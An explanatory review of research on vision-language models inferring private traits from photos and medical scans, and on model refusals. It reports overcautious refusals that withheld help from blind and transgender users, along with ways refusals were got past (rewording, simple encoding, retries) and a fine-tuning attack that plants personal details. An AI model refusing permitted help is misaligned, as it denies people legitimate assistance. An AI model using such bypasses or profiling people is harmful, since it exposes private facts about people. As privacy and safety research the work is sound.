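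Merging groups loses information in another way. A labeller scores better with broader categories, as GPT-4o did on FairFace. But a generator that produces an East Asian face for every request for "an Asian person" would pass an audit that has only one Asian category. Luo and colleagues use separate East Asian and South Asian categories for this reason.

An auditor can calculate the results under each treatment from the same set of labels, provided that the labeller was allowed to use the difficult categories. If the ranking of the generators changes between treatments, as it does in the table, people need to look at the disputed pictures before the auditor can say which generator is more balanced.

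## Inferring private attributes from rooms, places and scans

A photograph can reveal facts about someone who isn't in it. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, showed GPT-4V a photograph of a dormitory room with a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall. The model recognised the football team's logo and inferred that the student who lived there was probably from Wisconsin, the team's home state.

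To infer where the student lives, the model had to combine the logo with general knowledge about where the team plays and the fact that many of its fans live nearby. A local food brand in a kitchen or a college crest on a mug can support the same kind of inference. Sometimes the model also has to find the clue. In another example, GPT-4V could not read a small document in a picture of a kitchen, but it identified the document as a possible clue and selected the area to enlarge. The enlarged picture showed a Colorado tax form.

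### A test on Reddit photographs

Tömekçe and colleagues collected pictures from Reddit, where people usually post under pseudonyms, and mostly avoided pictures of people. They labelled each picture themselves with whatever they could work out about the person who posted it, using web searches and as much time as they liked. They then read each poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label the comments contradicted, which left 554 labels covering eight attributes.

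GPT-4V did best of the seven models tested, with 77.6% of its answers correct. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, scored 66.4%, and the weakest, LLaVA 1.5, scored 53.3%. Some models refused many questions at first, but rewording the request often avoided the refusal. The ranking closely followed the models' scores on a general test of visual reasoning, so the researchers expected later models to do better.

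GPT-4V was right about sex 94.5% of the time but about income only 46.3% of the time. It was right about where the person lived 87.0% of the time when naming the correct country was enough, and 58.4% of the time when it had to match the full detail of the label, often a state or city. Letting it enlarge parts of the picture added 6.5 percentage points.

Only 54 of the labels came from pictures that showed part of the person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V scored 88.9% on these and 76.4% on the rest, so it could usually infer the attribute without seeing any of the person.

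### What annotators' labels can establish

The 77.6% figure for GPT-4V covers only labels that the annotators could infer reliably. If a bedroom gave no hint of its owner's income, the test had no income question for that picture. The figure therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4V can work out three-quarters of the private facts about anyone who posts a picture.

Suppose 30 of 100 pictures contain a clue to the owner's occupation, and a model gets 23 of those 30 right, or 77%. If it also guesses for the other 70 and gets 7 right, it is right about only 30 of the 100 people. A test like this one would give an accuracy of 77% and leave out the 63 wrong guesses about people whose pictures held no clue.

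The scoring can also count cautious answers as errors. Gemini-Pro scored 52.3% on inferring sex, mostly because it often replied that a picture without a person didn't show anyone's sex.

Annotators and models may share assumptions too. If both assume a pink bedroom belongs to a woman, they will agree even when it belongs to a man, and the mistake will be visible only if his comments reveal his sex.

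People also disagree about what an image reveals. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 17 people judged which of 22 attributes someone could infer from each of 65 images. They agreed over 90% of the time on clear-cut attributes such as medical or financial information. They agreed only 55% to 68% of the time on more subjective ones such as race, emotional state and lifestyle, compared with the 50% expected if two people answered by coin toss.

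Researchers can therefore use annotators' labels to check whether a model's inferences match those of a human investigator who takes their time. They have to ask the person concerned to find out whether the model or the investigator is right.

### Ten photographs of one person

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations for *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*. Each volunteer supplied ten photographs and 12 facts about themselves, including age, income, health and personality type.

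The researchers' system first describes each photograph, then looks for connections within groups of three. A language model uses these notes to draft a profile, generates questions about missing details and produces final answers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system scored 90.5 out of 100, compared with 79.7 when the same model received all ten photographs with a single prompt. Fifty people who tried the task on a sample of the volunteers scored 75.5.

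These scores include partial credit for near misses on most attributes, so they are not percentages of correct answers. If a scale has five steps and an answer loses 25 points for each step of error, someone who always picks the middle step never scores below 50.

The volunteers had also chosen photographs that contained clues to the facts, and some had swapped their own pictures for similar public ones. Ten random pictures from a phone might reveal less. Choosing the photographs this way also complicates the finding that more photographs help. With a single prompt, Claude's score rose from 62.2 with five photographs to 79.7 with ten, but the full set had been chosen to cover 12 facts, so leaving out half of it was bound to remove some of the clues.

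### Adding what people write

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on AI-generated social media posts and pictures for more than 500 invented users. GPT-4o and a version of Qwen scored each answer from 0 to 100, although GPT-4o and a Qwen model were also among the six tested.

Adding the pictures raised the average score for sex from 18.5 to 92.9 and for age from 7.2 to 44.0. It lowered the score for hobbies from 70.2 to 61.6, perhaps because people often state their hobbies in writing and the pictures added confusion. Gemini scored 99.8 for sex, but every model scored below 6 for income.

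The high score for sex is weak evidence that models can infer sex from rooms and objects, since many of the pictures could show the user. The pictures also came from an image generator prompted with descriptions based on the user's profile, so a model could score well by recognising the generator's stereotypes.

The next table shows the best-performing model in each of the three studies. The first column is a percentage of correct answers, and the other two are scores out of 100.

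| Attribute | One picture, GPT-4V | Ten pictures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Pictures and posts, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.5% | 91.4 | 99.8 |
| Age | 74.4% | 96.1 | 66.0 |
| Home location or region | 87.0% | 96.3 | 56.4 |
| Occupation | 77.4% | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| Education | 77.8% | not tested | 7.2 |
| Relationship status | 69.2% | not tested | 27.3 |
| Health | not tested | 87.8 | 50.7 |
| Income | 46.3% | 93.6 | 1.2 |

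Scores for income range from 1 to 94, far too wide a spread to come from the models alone. In the first study, the correct answer was an income category that annotators had inferred from the picture. In the second, volunteers gave their own income level, and near misses earned credit. In the third, a program generated the income, and the posts and pictures may have contained no evidence of it. Human participants in that study scored zero on income. Scores for sex and occupation are more consistent, all above 75.

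### What a profile costs

Labelling the Reddit pictures took Tömekçe and colleagues about 40 hours, which they valued at $1,400. GPT-4V processed them in five minutes for $12, making it 480 times faster and about 117 times cheaper. At those 2024 prices, each label cost roughly 2 cents from the model and $2.50 from people.

Anyone could always study a person's photographs by hand, but few would spend hours on a stranger, so most people had some protection. A fraudster who can profile everyone on a forum with a vision-language model for a few cents each no longer has to choose a target first.

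The 480-fold figure probably overstates the difference in speed. The annotators had to discover what each picture revealed, while the model received a specific question that the annotators had already found answerable. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, people took 11 minutes 29 seconds per profile and the system took 3 minutes 23 seconds. Li and colleagues' participants needed 486 minutes for a task that took the models 57 to 196 minutes. But an attacker can run many copies of a model at once, so the price per profile is more of a limit than the time.

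The models' lead in accuracy is also uneven. Li and colleagues report an average of 54.3 for Gemini and 37.1 for people, but Gemini's 12 published scores average 49.2. People did better on education (35.0 against 16.5) and relationship status (30.0 against 20.5).

### From a description to a name

Inferring that a room belongs to a student from Wisconsin is different from recognising whose room it is. Recognition needs something to match the picture against, such as an earlier photograph with a name attached.

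*DP^2-VL* (2026) describes an attack that supplies this match in advance. The attacker fine-tunes a vision-language model on one person's photographs, paired with captions that give the person's name, property and relationships. When someone later shows the model another of that person's pictures, it repeats those details. Because the model is recalling what it was trained on rather than inferring from clues in the room, its accuracy doesn't measure how well it could profile a stranger.

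In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could connect scattered records to one individual. They invented 40 people and gave each of them ten images and a written description, connected by identifiers such as a face or a name. A model might have to link a face to a place, then link that place to an identity. Of the 18 models tested on this kind of reasoning, 11 scored above 0.8 out of 1.

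Model size made little difference. Qwen3-VL scored 0.871 with 4 billion parameters and 0.874 with 32 billion. GPT-5 scored only 0.509, but it refused about half of the tasks, and the researchers counted refusals as failures. The test is easier than finding a stranger because the researchers had planted the connections and the models had to tell apart only 40 people.

Someone can still identify a person by combining inferences. Tsaprazlis and colleagues describe a picture showing a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device. None of these identifies the patient on its own, but together they may leave only a few candidates. They also cite a finding that postal code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

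For example, in a town of 50,000 adults, a model might infer from someone's pictures that she is a woman (half of the adults), in her thirties (a fifth) and a cellist (one in 100). If these attributes are unrelated, about 50 people fit all three. But if each inference is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. Otherwise, she isn't among those 50 people.

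### Where a photograph was taken

Models can often infer where a photo was taken even after its GPS data is removed. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details) among the risks.

Geolocation accuracy depends on the kind of image. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues) reports 61% accuracy on images that resemble social media posts but poor results on generic street views. *GEO-Detective* (2026) adds tools such as reverse image search, and warns that ordinary users can now locate images accurately.

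Whether revealing a photo's location breaches privacy depends on the context. A tourist who posts a picture of a famous landmark probably doesn't mind people knowing where it is, while someone photographed at a protest may mind very much. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. Contextual integrity is the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it.

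Annotators decided how much a model should disclose about the location of each of 1,200 pictures: nothing, the country or city, or the exact place. The researchers then asked 14 models where each picture was taken. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Disclosed too much | Disclosed too little | Matched the annotators | Located within 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 45.3% | 28.7% |
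| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% | 23.9% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.5% | 22.0% | 48.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% | 10.1% |

All five models matched the annotators about half of the time, but their mistakes differed. GPT-5 mostly overshared, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly withheld locations that the annotators considered harmless. GPT-4.1 mini overshared less often than the full GPT-4.1 (44.0%), which the researchers attribute to its lower confidence about where pictures were taken.

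Some models were better at choosing the right level of disclosure than at keeping to it in their answers. When GPT-5 had to choose the level from a list, with guidance, it agreed with the annotators 64.7% of the time, almost 20 points more than when it simply answered the question. Developers might be able to close that gap, and *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) tests one attempt on the same pictures.

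The annotators judged what the people who shared the pictures would probably want, without asking them. Pairs of annotators agreed well after training (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their guidelines already required them to withhold the location in cases such as pictures of children or political protests. Their agreement therefore shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, but not that the people who shared the pictures would have chosen the same rules.

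### Confident answers about the wrong person

A model can give an exact location that is badly wrong. When Yang and colleagues pressed GPT-5 for exact locations, it gave one for 96% of the pictures whose owners didn't seem to want to share where they were taken. Across all the pictures, though, it was within 1 km only 32% of the time, so most of its exact answers were probably wrong. Someone using such an answer to find the person in the picture could go to a stranger's home instead.

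Explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. GPT-4V's reasoning about the Packers logo would sound just as plausible if the student came from Texas and a roommate had put up the flag. The student wouldn't know about the inference, and so couldn't correct it.

Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o placed too many people in higher socioeconomic categories. A landlord or charity that relied on these classifications would tend to overestimate what people could afford.

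When an attribute is rare, most positive answers can be wrong even if the model is usually right, just as most "minority" labels were wrong when the lender's minority was very small. If 2% of people have an illness, and a model flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else, 73% of the people it flags are healthy. An auditor who knew these rates could correct the estimate of how many people are ill, but an employer who turned down everyone the model flagged would mostly reject people for an illness they don't have.

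### Sex and race in medical scans

Medical images can contain personal information that clinicians don't normally look for. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from radiology images with high accuracy, even after researchers degraded the images. Written radiology reports seldom mention a patient's demographic group.

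Part of the signal may come from how staff took the image. Bhosale and colleagues note that the type of machine, the hospital and the angle of the X-ray can correlate with demographic group. A model that writes radiology reports may use these correlations as shortcuts and write worse reports for some groups. The researchers trained their model to discard information about age, race and sex, which reduced the differences in report quality between groups.

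Replacing a scan with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, doesn't necessarily remove private information. A hospital might share embeddings instead of scans, believing that this protects patients better. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues tested this protection in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (October 2026), using five models that convert images into embeddings. The models don't process text, and their developers hadn't trained them to identify patients or their sex.

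The researchers used brain scans from two collections, OASIS-2 (150 people) and MIRIAD (69 people). They trained a simple classifier to predict each patient's recorded sex from the embeddings and tested it on patients excluded from training. They also checked whether the most similar embedding in the collection came from another scan of the same patient. In the table, accuracy for sex is the average of the rates for women and men.

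| Model | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD | Same patient, OASIS-2 | Same patient, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 90.9% | 95.5% | 57.6% | 98.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | 86.3% | 88.5% | 13.9% | 89.6% |
| DINO-ViT | 78.9% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 98.7% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 70.1% | 77.9% | 66.5% | 97.9% |
| AnatCL | 67.7% | 69.5% | 92.1% | 99.7% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

A model can do well at hiding patients' sex but badly at hiding their identity, or the reverse. AnatCL's embeddings revealed the least about sex but were the easiest to match to a patient. SAM-Med3D's were the hardest to match, yet sex could be inferred from them more than 86% of the time. A hospital that tested only for matching might choose SAM-Med3D and still disclose most patients' sex.

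An attacker can infer a patient's sex from a scan using only scans of other people whose sex is recorded. To recognize the patient by matching scans, the attacker needs another scan of the same person, and a name only if they want to know who it is. MIRIAD makes matching easier because it has up to 12 scans per person, some from the same visit.

Critics of an earlier study of eye images and chest X-rays argued that it had matched patients through near-identical images rather than lasting features of their bodies. This could also explain some of the MIRIAD matches, but it fits OASIS-2 less well because each patient's scans there were taken at least a year apart. Just 15 standard measurements of brain anatomy were also enough to match 75.0% of the OASIS-2 scans and 99.9% of the MIRIAD scans, which suggests that people can be identified by the shape of the brain itself.

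A hospital with no record of patients' race might infer it from X-rays to check whether a diagnostic model works equally well for everyone. This audit could mislead in the same way as the office door audit if the model that infers race relies partly on signs of a portable X-ray machine, and staff use that machine for the sickest patients. Errors in the inferred race would then depend on how ill patients were, which probably also affects the diagnostic model's accuracy.

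## Traits that a photograph cannot show, and when models refuse

A portrait can show that a man has grey hair and is wearing a suit, but not whether he is honest, what he believes or whom he is attracted to. Many vision-language models will answer questions about these hidden traits anyway. Developers have trained some models to refuse, and researchers have also tried retraining models on cleaned data and altering photographs before anyone posts them.

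### Visible features and unsupported claims

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the risks and safeguards of an early GPT-4 model that accepted images. It defines an ungrounded inference as one that neither the picture nor the user's text justifies, such as an answer to "what job does she have?" about a picture of a person.

An inference is grounded when the picture contains evidence for it, whatever the topic. A face doesn't reveal a job, but a firefighter's uniform is good evidence of one. A cross on a necklace is some evidence of faith, and a room may contain clues to its owner's income.

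Perceived race and gender are different, because a photograph shows how a person looks to others. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) makes a similar distinction for voices. The model should answer questions about a speaker's accent cautiously, since an accent is audible, but refuse to judge the speaker's intelligence, religious beliefs or criminal history.

A model can label a trait correctly even when the photograph gives no evidence of it, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a face contains the information. In a town where 70% of people are Christian, a model that labels everyone Christian is right 70% of the time, and it would do just as well without the photographs.

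### When the right answer is "cannot tell"

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested how often models make unsupported claims about hiring, law and healthcare. It asked eight models 69 questions, 38 multiple-choice and 31 requiring a written answer, about each of 1,505 UTKFace photographs of adults aged 25 to 65. Each model answered nearly 104,000 questions in total.

Some multiple-choice questions include the information needed to answer them. One says that the candidate has enough experience and qualifications, then asks whether to invite them to an interview. The right answer is "Yes", whatever the face looks like. Other questions don't include such information and ask whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, a police officer or a suspect, or a criminal or a law-abiding civilian. The only right answer to these is "Cannot tell".

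In the table, sound answers are multiple-choice answers that match the answer key. Adverse answers, such as "Suspect", "Sick" or "No" to an interview, put the person at a disadvantage. An unsupported answer is any answer other than "Cannot tell" to one of 14 questions about stereotypes that can't be answered from a face. Each gap is the largest difference between groups, in percentage points. A separate language model judged whether the written answers were biased.

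| Model | Sound answers | Gap in adverse answers | Unsupported answers | Gap in unsupported answers | Biased written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 0.4 | 5.4% | 7.1 | 12.2% |
| InternVL3 | 88.1% | 0.3 | 7.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7% | 2.0 | 13.1% | 11.7 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 0.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 1.2 | 31.9% | 8.1 | 11.2% |
| CogVLM | 62.3% | 2.1 | 30.6% | 2.7 | 21.9% |
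| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 4.0 | 82.2% | 9.3 | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9% | 6.2 | 99.0% | 0.7 | 14.6% |

Llama-3.2-Vision gave unsupported answers 99% of the time but had the smallest gap between groups in that rate. The gap had to be small because no group's rate can exceed 100%, so two groups of equal size that average 99% can differ by at most 2 points. Ovis2.5 gave unsupported answers only 5.4% of the time, but its gap was ten times as large as Llama's, so an auditor who compared only the gaps would choose Llama.

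That small gap also reflects only how often Llama answered. Its gap in adverse answers was the largest of the eight models. On the healthcare questions, it gave adverse answers for 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women.

A gap of less than one percentage point can also be a large ratio. InternVL3 gave adverse healthcare answers for 0.9% of Black people and 0.1% of Asian people, a ratio of nine to one. That ratio is very uncertain because the test had 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, so 0.1% is about one answer out of 1,026. Khazaie and colleagues don't report confidence intervals. Their hiring result for Qwen2.5-VL is based on far more answers. The model gave adverse answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women, or roughly 500 answers about men and 90 about women.

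The models did best on hiring, where an average of 82.2% of their answers were sound, against 60.0% in law and 56.5% in healthcare. Much of this difference comes from the mix of questions. In hiring, 15 of the 21 multiple-choice questions have a right answer other than "Cannot tell", compared with one of nine in law and one of eight in healthcare. A model that never chose "Cannot tell" could therefore score up to 71% in hiring but no more than 13% in law or healthcare.

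A model that always replied "Cannot tell" would average 68% across the three areas, a higher score than four of the eight models. It would be useless to an employer because it would ignore the qualifications stated in the question. GPT-5.2 may have been too cautious. It rarely gave unsupported answers, but only 67.4% of its hiring answers were sound, so most of its hiring mistakes must have been on questions that supplied the evidence. It may have declined to recommend anyone, and the scoring counts replies outside the listed options as wrong.

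Parts of the answer key are debatable. One question is whether a patient appears to be in pain, which a photograph can show through a grimace. "Healthy" and "Law-abiding civilian" also count as unsupported, just as "Sick" and "Criminal" do, although they do less harm. Llama's 99% therefore does not measure how often it gave insulting answers.

InternVL3 did well on the multiple-choice questions, but the judge flagged 10% of its written answers as biased. The written answers are harder to interpret because some of the prompts invite biased content, for example by asking why someone might mistakenly find the person threatening.

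### Income, politics and religion

In *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked models about people's income, education, political leaning and religion. They collected 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Every group had the same mix of occupations, so a difference in estimated income between men and women can't come from the men having better-paid jobs.

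The multiple-choice questions didn't include "cannot tell" as an option. The choices for religion were Islam, Christianity, Hinduism and Buddhism, which left no correct answer for a Jewish person or an atheist.

GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all refused to answer the multiple-choice questions in plain English. When the questions were in a simple code, GPT-4V and Gemini answered them, while GPT-4o still refused. The answers showed that GPT-4V and Gemini had learned to refuse without losing the underlying stereotypes. Gemini assigned higher incomes to men than to women, as did the open model LLaVA, and both Gemini and GPT-4V associated men with more education.

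LLaVA assigned religions according to ethnicity, while GPT-4V labelled people Christian regardless of ethnicity. GPT-4V's answers were as unsupported as LLaVA's, but testing only for differences between ethnic groups would not have revealed the problem.

Three of the five models refused a multiple-choice question about a person's income, but all five answered when the researchers asked them to compare two people, for example on whether the person in the first image earned more than the person in the second. Both questions require the same unsupported guess about income.

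### The claim that faces reveal sexual orientation

Some researchers claim that faces do contain this kind of information. *Physiognomy Revisited* cites a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, which reported that neural networks detected sexual orientation from facial images more accurately than people did, and a 2010 study by Nicholas Rule and Nalini Ambady, which reported that Democrats and Republicans can be told apart by their faces. Researchers who publish such studies often stress that the correlations are probabilistic and that predictions can be wrong.

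Critics reply that the classifiers probably detect how people present themselves, for example through grooming and photo style, rather than anything biological. *Physiognomy Revisited* mentions research suggesting that gay people may choose more vibrant backgrounds in their profile pictures.

Suppose that 60% of gay men and 20% of straight men on a dating site use a brightly coloured background. A classifier that used only the background would classify 70% of the men correctly in a sample with equal numbers of each. It would do no better than chance on passport photographs, which all have plain backgrounds. The 70% accuracy would be a real result for pictures on that site, but it would not be evidence that faces reveal sexual orientation.

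The original results can therefore be true even if the critics' explanation is right, but in that case they may not hold in another country, in another decade or on another kind of photograph. Removing the background doesn't rule out this explanation, because hairstyle, make-up and expression are also part of how people present themselves.

A classifier can put people in danger even if it detects only style. According to *Physiognomy Revisited*, 66 countries criminalise same-sex activity. A government in one of them could use such a classifier against anyone whose pictures fit the pattern, gay or straight.

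Similar work on crime has a worse record. In the nineteenth century, Cesare Lombroso claimed that physical traits could identify criminals, but scientists have since discredited his theory. A journal retracted a 2020 paper in which researchers claimed to detect criminal tendencies from faces.

### Refusing to judge but agreeing to draw

*Physiognomy Revisited* also tested whether models that refuse to judge sexual orientation will still depict it in images. The researchers gave 150 AI-generated faces to two models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from OpenAI, and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused, usually replying that a picture can't show this. When shown two people and asked which was more likely to be gay, the models refused more than 90% of the time.

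The researchers then asked the models to edit 1,002 generated faces. Each request named one of four racial or ethnic groups and asked the model to make the person look gay or straight without adding people, flags or symbols. Google's model refused five of the 8,016 requests, and OpenAI's refused 24% of them even after five attempts.

To check whether the edits followed a pattern, the researchers trained classifiers to tell the "gay" versions from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, but did little better than chance when both sets of pictures came from the same type of request. Accuracy was still 85% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face. It fell to 72% when they used only faces with fairly neutral expressions, so expression explains part of the pattern but not all of it.

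These classifiers detect stereotypes in the generated images. The people pictured aren't real and have no sexual orientation, so the accuracy figures can't support the older claims that faces reveal it.

The stereotypes also affected what the models wrote. The researchers asked for short character sketches of the people in the edited pictures without mentioning the edits. The models mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" versions and contact sports more often for the "straight" ones. A model can thus treat people differently based on their apparent orientation without naming it.

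The researchers ran most of these tests in December 2025 and early January 2026. They informally repeated some of the editing requests as late as August 2026 and found similar patterns.

### Refusals in system cards and in outside tests

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, to name sensitive traits such as age or race, and to make ungrounded inferences. Some of the training examples came from outside experts whom the company had asked to provoke bad answers. If asked about someone's personality type, for example, the model was supposed to refuse briefly. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4V refused 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences and more than 98% of requests to identify someone. OpenAI called the approach conservative and hoped that later models could answer questions about people in low-risk situations.

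A refusal rate of 100% on a developer's own prompts doesn't guarantee the same rate on others' prompts. GPT-4V answered the *VisBias* questions that compared two people's income or education, although one of OpenAI's own examples of an ungrounded inference, "who is more dangerous?", is also a comparison.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o to answer some questions about voices cautiously instead of refusing them. In a test of whether it refused unsupported questions and answered plausible ones, the model responded correctly 84% of the time, up from 60% for an early version.

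In the *FairLens* test, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers to 7% of the questions about stereotypes, compared with 32% for the open model Qwen3-VL. Refusal therefore depends heavily on the model.

### Refusals that vary by group and by run

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, asked GPT-4V to label gender in 630 photographs, then repeated the test with prompts in which the user claimed different identities. The model refused to label 56% of the photographs when the user claimed to be white and transgender. It refused 32% when the user claimed to be Native American or Alaska Native and transgender, and 18% when the user claimed to be Native American or Alaska Native and non-binary. It refused much less often when the user claimed to be a man or a woman.

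The extra refusals mainly meant that transgender and non-binary users got less help than other users with the same task. They did not consistently protect the people pictured, since another user could get a label for the same photograph.

In the editing experiment, refusal rates varied with the group named in the request. OpenAI's model refused requests containing "gay" more often than those containing "straight", and requests for Asian or Hispanic faces more often than those for Black or white ones. With an early prompt about criminal records, it refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look like a Black person with a criminal record and 17.3% of requests for a Black person without one. Such refusals may prevent racist pictures. But after the researchers changed the prompt to rule out mugshots and police signs, both companies' models carried out more than 97% of the requests.

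The researchers sent each editing request five times, and OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. Google's model was more consistent, mostly because it almost never refused. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will refuse all five attempts only 8% of the time, so such refusals mainly stop people who don't try again.

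### What ordinary descriptions give away

A model can refuse a direct question about gender but still begin a description of the same picture with "a woman". *Safe-LLaVA* (Kim, Sirnam and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRISM, a test that measures both behaviours. It has 2,200 images and covers age, gender, race, eye colour and body weight. For each image, the model gets three general requests, such as to explain the image in detail, and two direct questions about each attribute, one of which tells it not to refuse.

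The researchers also tried to remove the cause from LLaVA's training data. They found that it contained more than 400,000 references to gender and 54,000 to age. They had GPT-4o rewrite the data, replacing words such as "woman" with "person" and answering direct questions about the five attributes with a standard refusal. They then trained new models, called Safe-LLaVA, on the cleaned data.

A GPT model judged the results in the table. The refusal rates are for the direct questions asked without the instruction not to refuse. For a fair comparison, the LLaVA-1.5 row shows a version that the researchers trained on the original data with the same settings as Safe-LLaVA.

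| Model | Direct questions refused | Descriptions that revealed gender | Descriptions that revealed any of the five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 63.0% | 57.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.9% | 28.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 0.4% | 92.9% | 98.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 9.6% | 89.4% | 93.7% |
| Safe-LLaVA 7B | 98.5% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

A model that often refuses direct questions about sensitive traits can still reveal them when it describes an image. InternVL3 refused far more direct questions than Qwen2.5-VL, but its descriptions revealed more. Kim and colleagues add that InternVL3's refusals were often statements that the answer was hard to determine from the image, which suggests uncertainty rather than concern for privacy. Telling InternVL3 not to refuse cut its refusal rate on questions about gender from 34.5% to 11.2%.

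Descriptions reveal gender more often than any other attribute, probably because English descriptions tend to use words such as "man" and "her". They mentioned race much less often, with LLaVA-1.5 doing so in about 1% of descriptions. Huang and colleagues found that models used "Black" and "Asian" prominently when describing people from those groups but seldom called white people white. Readers may therefore assume that a person is white if the description doesn't mention race.

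The exact percentages depend on which model is the judge. With a Gemini model as judge, 65% of Gemma's descriptions were classed as revealing gender, compared with 93% with the GPT model. Safe-LLaVA revealed far less than the other models under both judges.

Safe-LLaVA performed about as well as LLaVA-1.5 on four general tests, including ones on diagrams and on whether an object is present. These tests hardly measure how well a model describes people, the skill that the cleaned data would be most likely to weaken.

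Training on the cleaned data also may not remove the information from inside the model. Because LLaVA relies on CLIP to process images, someone with a copy of Safe-LLaVA might train a small classifier to extract gender from its embeddings. Anyone who wants the information can more easily use a different model, since nothing forces them to use Safe-LLaVA.

### Altering the photograph

People can alter a photograph before they post it, though they can't choose which model a stranger will use on it. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes small changes to an image's pixels so that models reveal less about the person.

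The method starts with pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one pair, the first answer mentions "a person sitting on a park bench", and the second adds the person's age, race and eye colour. The researchers measure the model's internal activity for both answers. The difference, averaged over many pairs, gives a direction in the model's internal space from revealing descriptions to discreet ones. They find a second direction in the same way, from answering a direct question to refusing it.

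A program then repeatedly adjusts the pixels to push the model's internal activity in the chosen direction, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The two directions are almost at right angles, so pushing the activity along one moves it little along the other. Protecting a picture against both descriptions and direct questions therefore requires a change that combines the two directions.

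The researchers tested the method on 400 pictures of people. When the program had access to the internals of the model that later described the picture, mentions of the five attributes fell by 60% to 86%, depending on the model. A separate set of changes, aimed at direct questions, raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 2.8% to 72.7%.

The protection aimed at descriptions lowered the models' accuracy on ordinary questions about images from 61–63% to 46–50%. Combining both protections in one image weakened each. For LLaVA-1.5, the combined version cut mentions by 48%, produced refusals 53% of the time and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions to 44%.

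The person posting a photograph can't inspect a company's model, so the changes have to work on models they weren't designed for. The table shows the reduction in mentions for three commercial models. The last two columns name the open model used to design the changes.

| Model describing the picture | Random noise | PrivMark, using LLaVA-1.5 | PrivMark, using Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.2% | 20.3% | 26.1% |
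| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.1% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.4% | 24.0% | 35.0% |

Random noise of the same strength also reduced mentions for two of the three models. PrivMark outperformed noise by 14 percentage points at best and by under 3 at worst. Even for Claude, about two-thirds of the mentions remained, and a stranger needs only one to learn the attribute.

Xing and colleagues warn against presenting the method as a guarantee. They haven't solved the problem of an attacker who knows how the protection works and designs a way around it. People could also use the method to evade legitimate systems, such as those that depend on estimating age. In a fairness audit, protected photographs would be another source of missing or wrong labels.

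### What refusals cost

Blind people can lose information that sighted people get by looking. In 2023, Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and low-vision people, tested an assistant based on GPT-4V. The trial began with nearly 200 users and grew to 16,000, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of their own faces and those of people they met or who appeared in social media posts. One tester wrote about the value of hearing descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

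OpenAI decided to let the Be My Eyes product describe people's features without identifying them by name. A model trained like Safe-LLaVA would be much less useful to the product's blind and low-vision users. If asked about a wedding photograph, it might describe "a person" standing beside "another person" and leave out details that sighted people could see.

How much a refusal hinders a fairness audit depends on the trait the model refuses to label. An auditor loses little when a model won't guess religion or sexual orientation from a face, because groups based on those guesses would mostly reflect the model's stereotypes. One exception is an audit of people who discriminate on appearance, such as landlords who turn away anyone who looks Muslim to them, though the model's guesses may not match the landlords' impressions.

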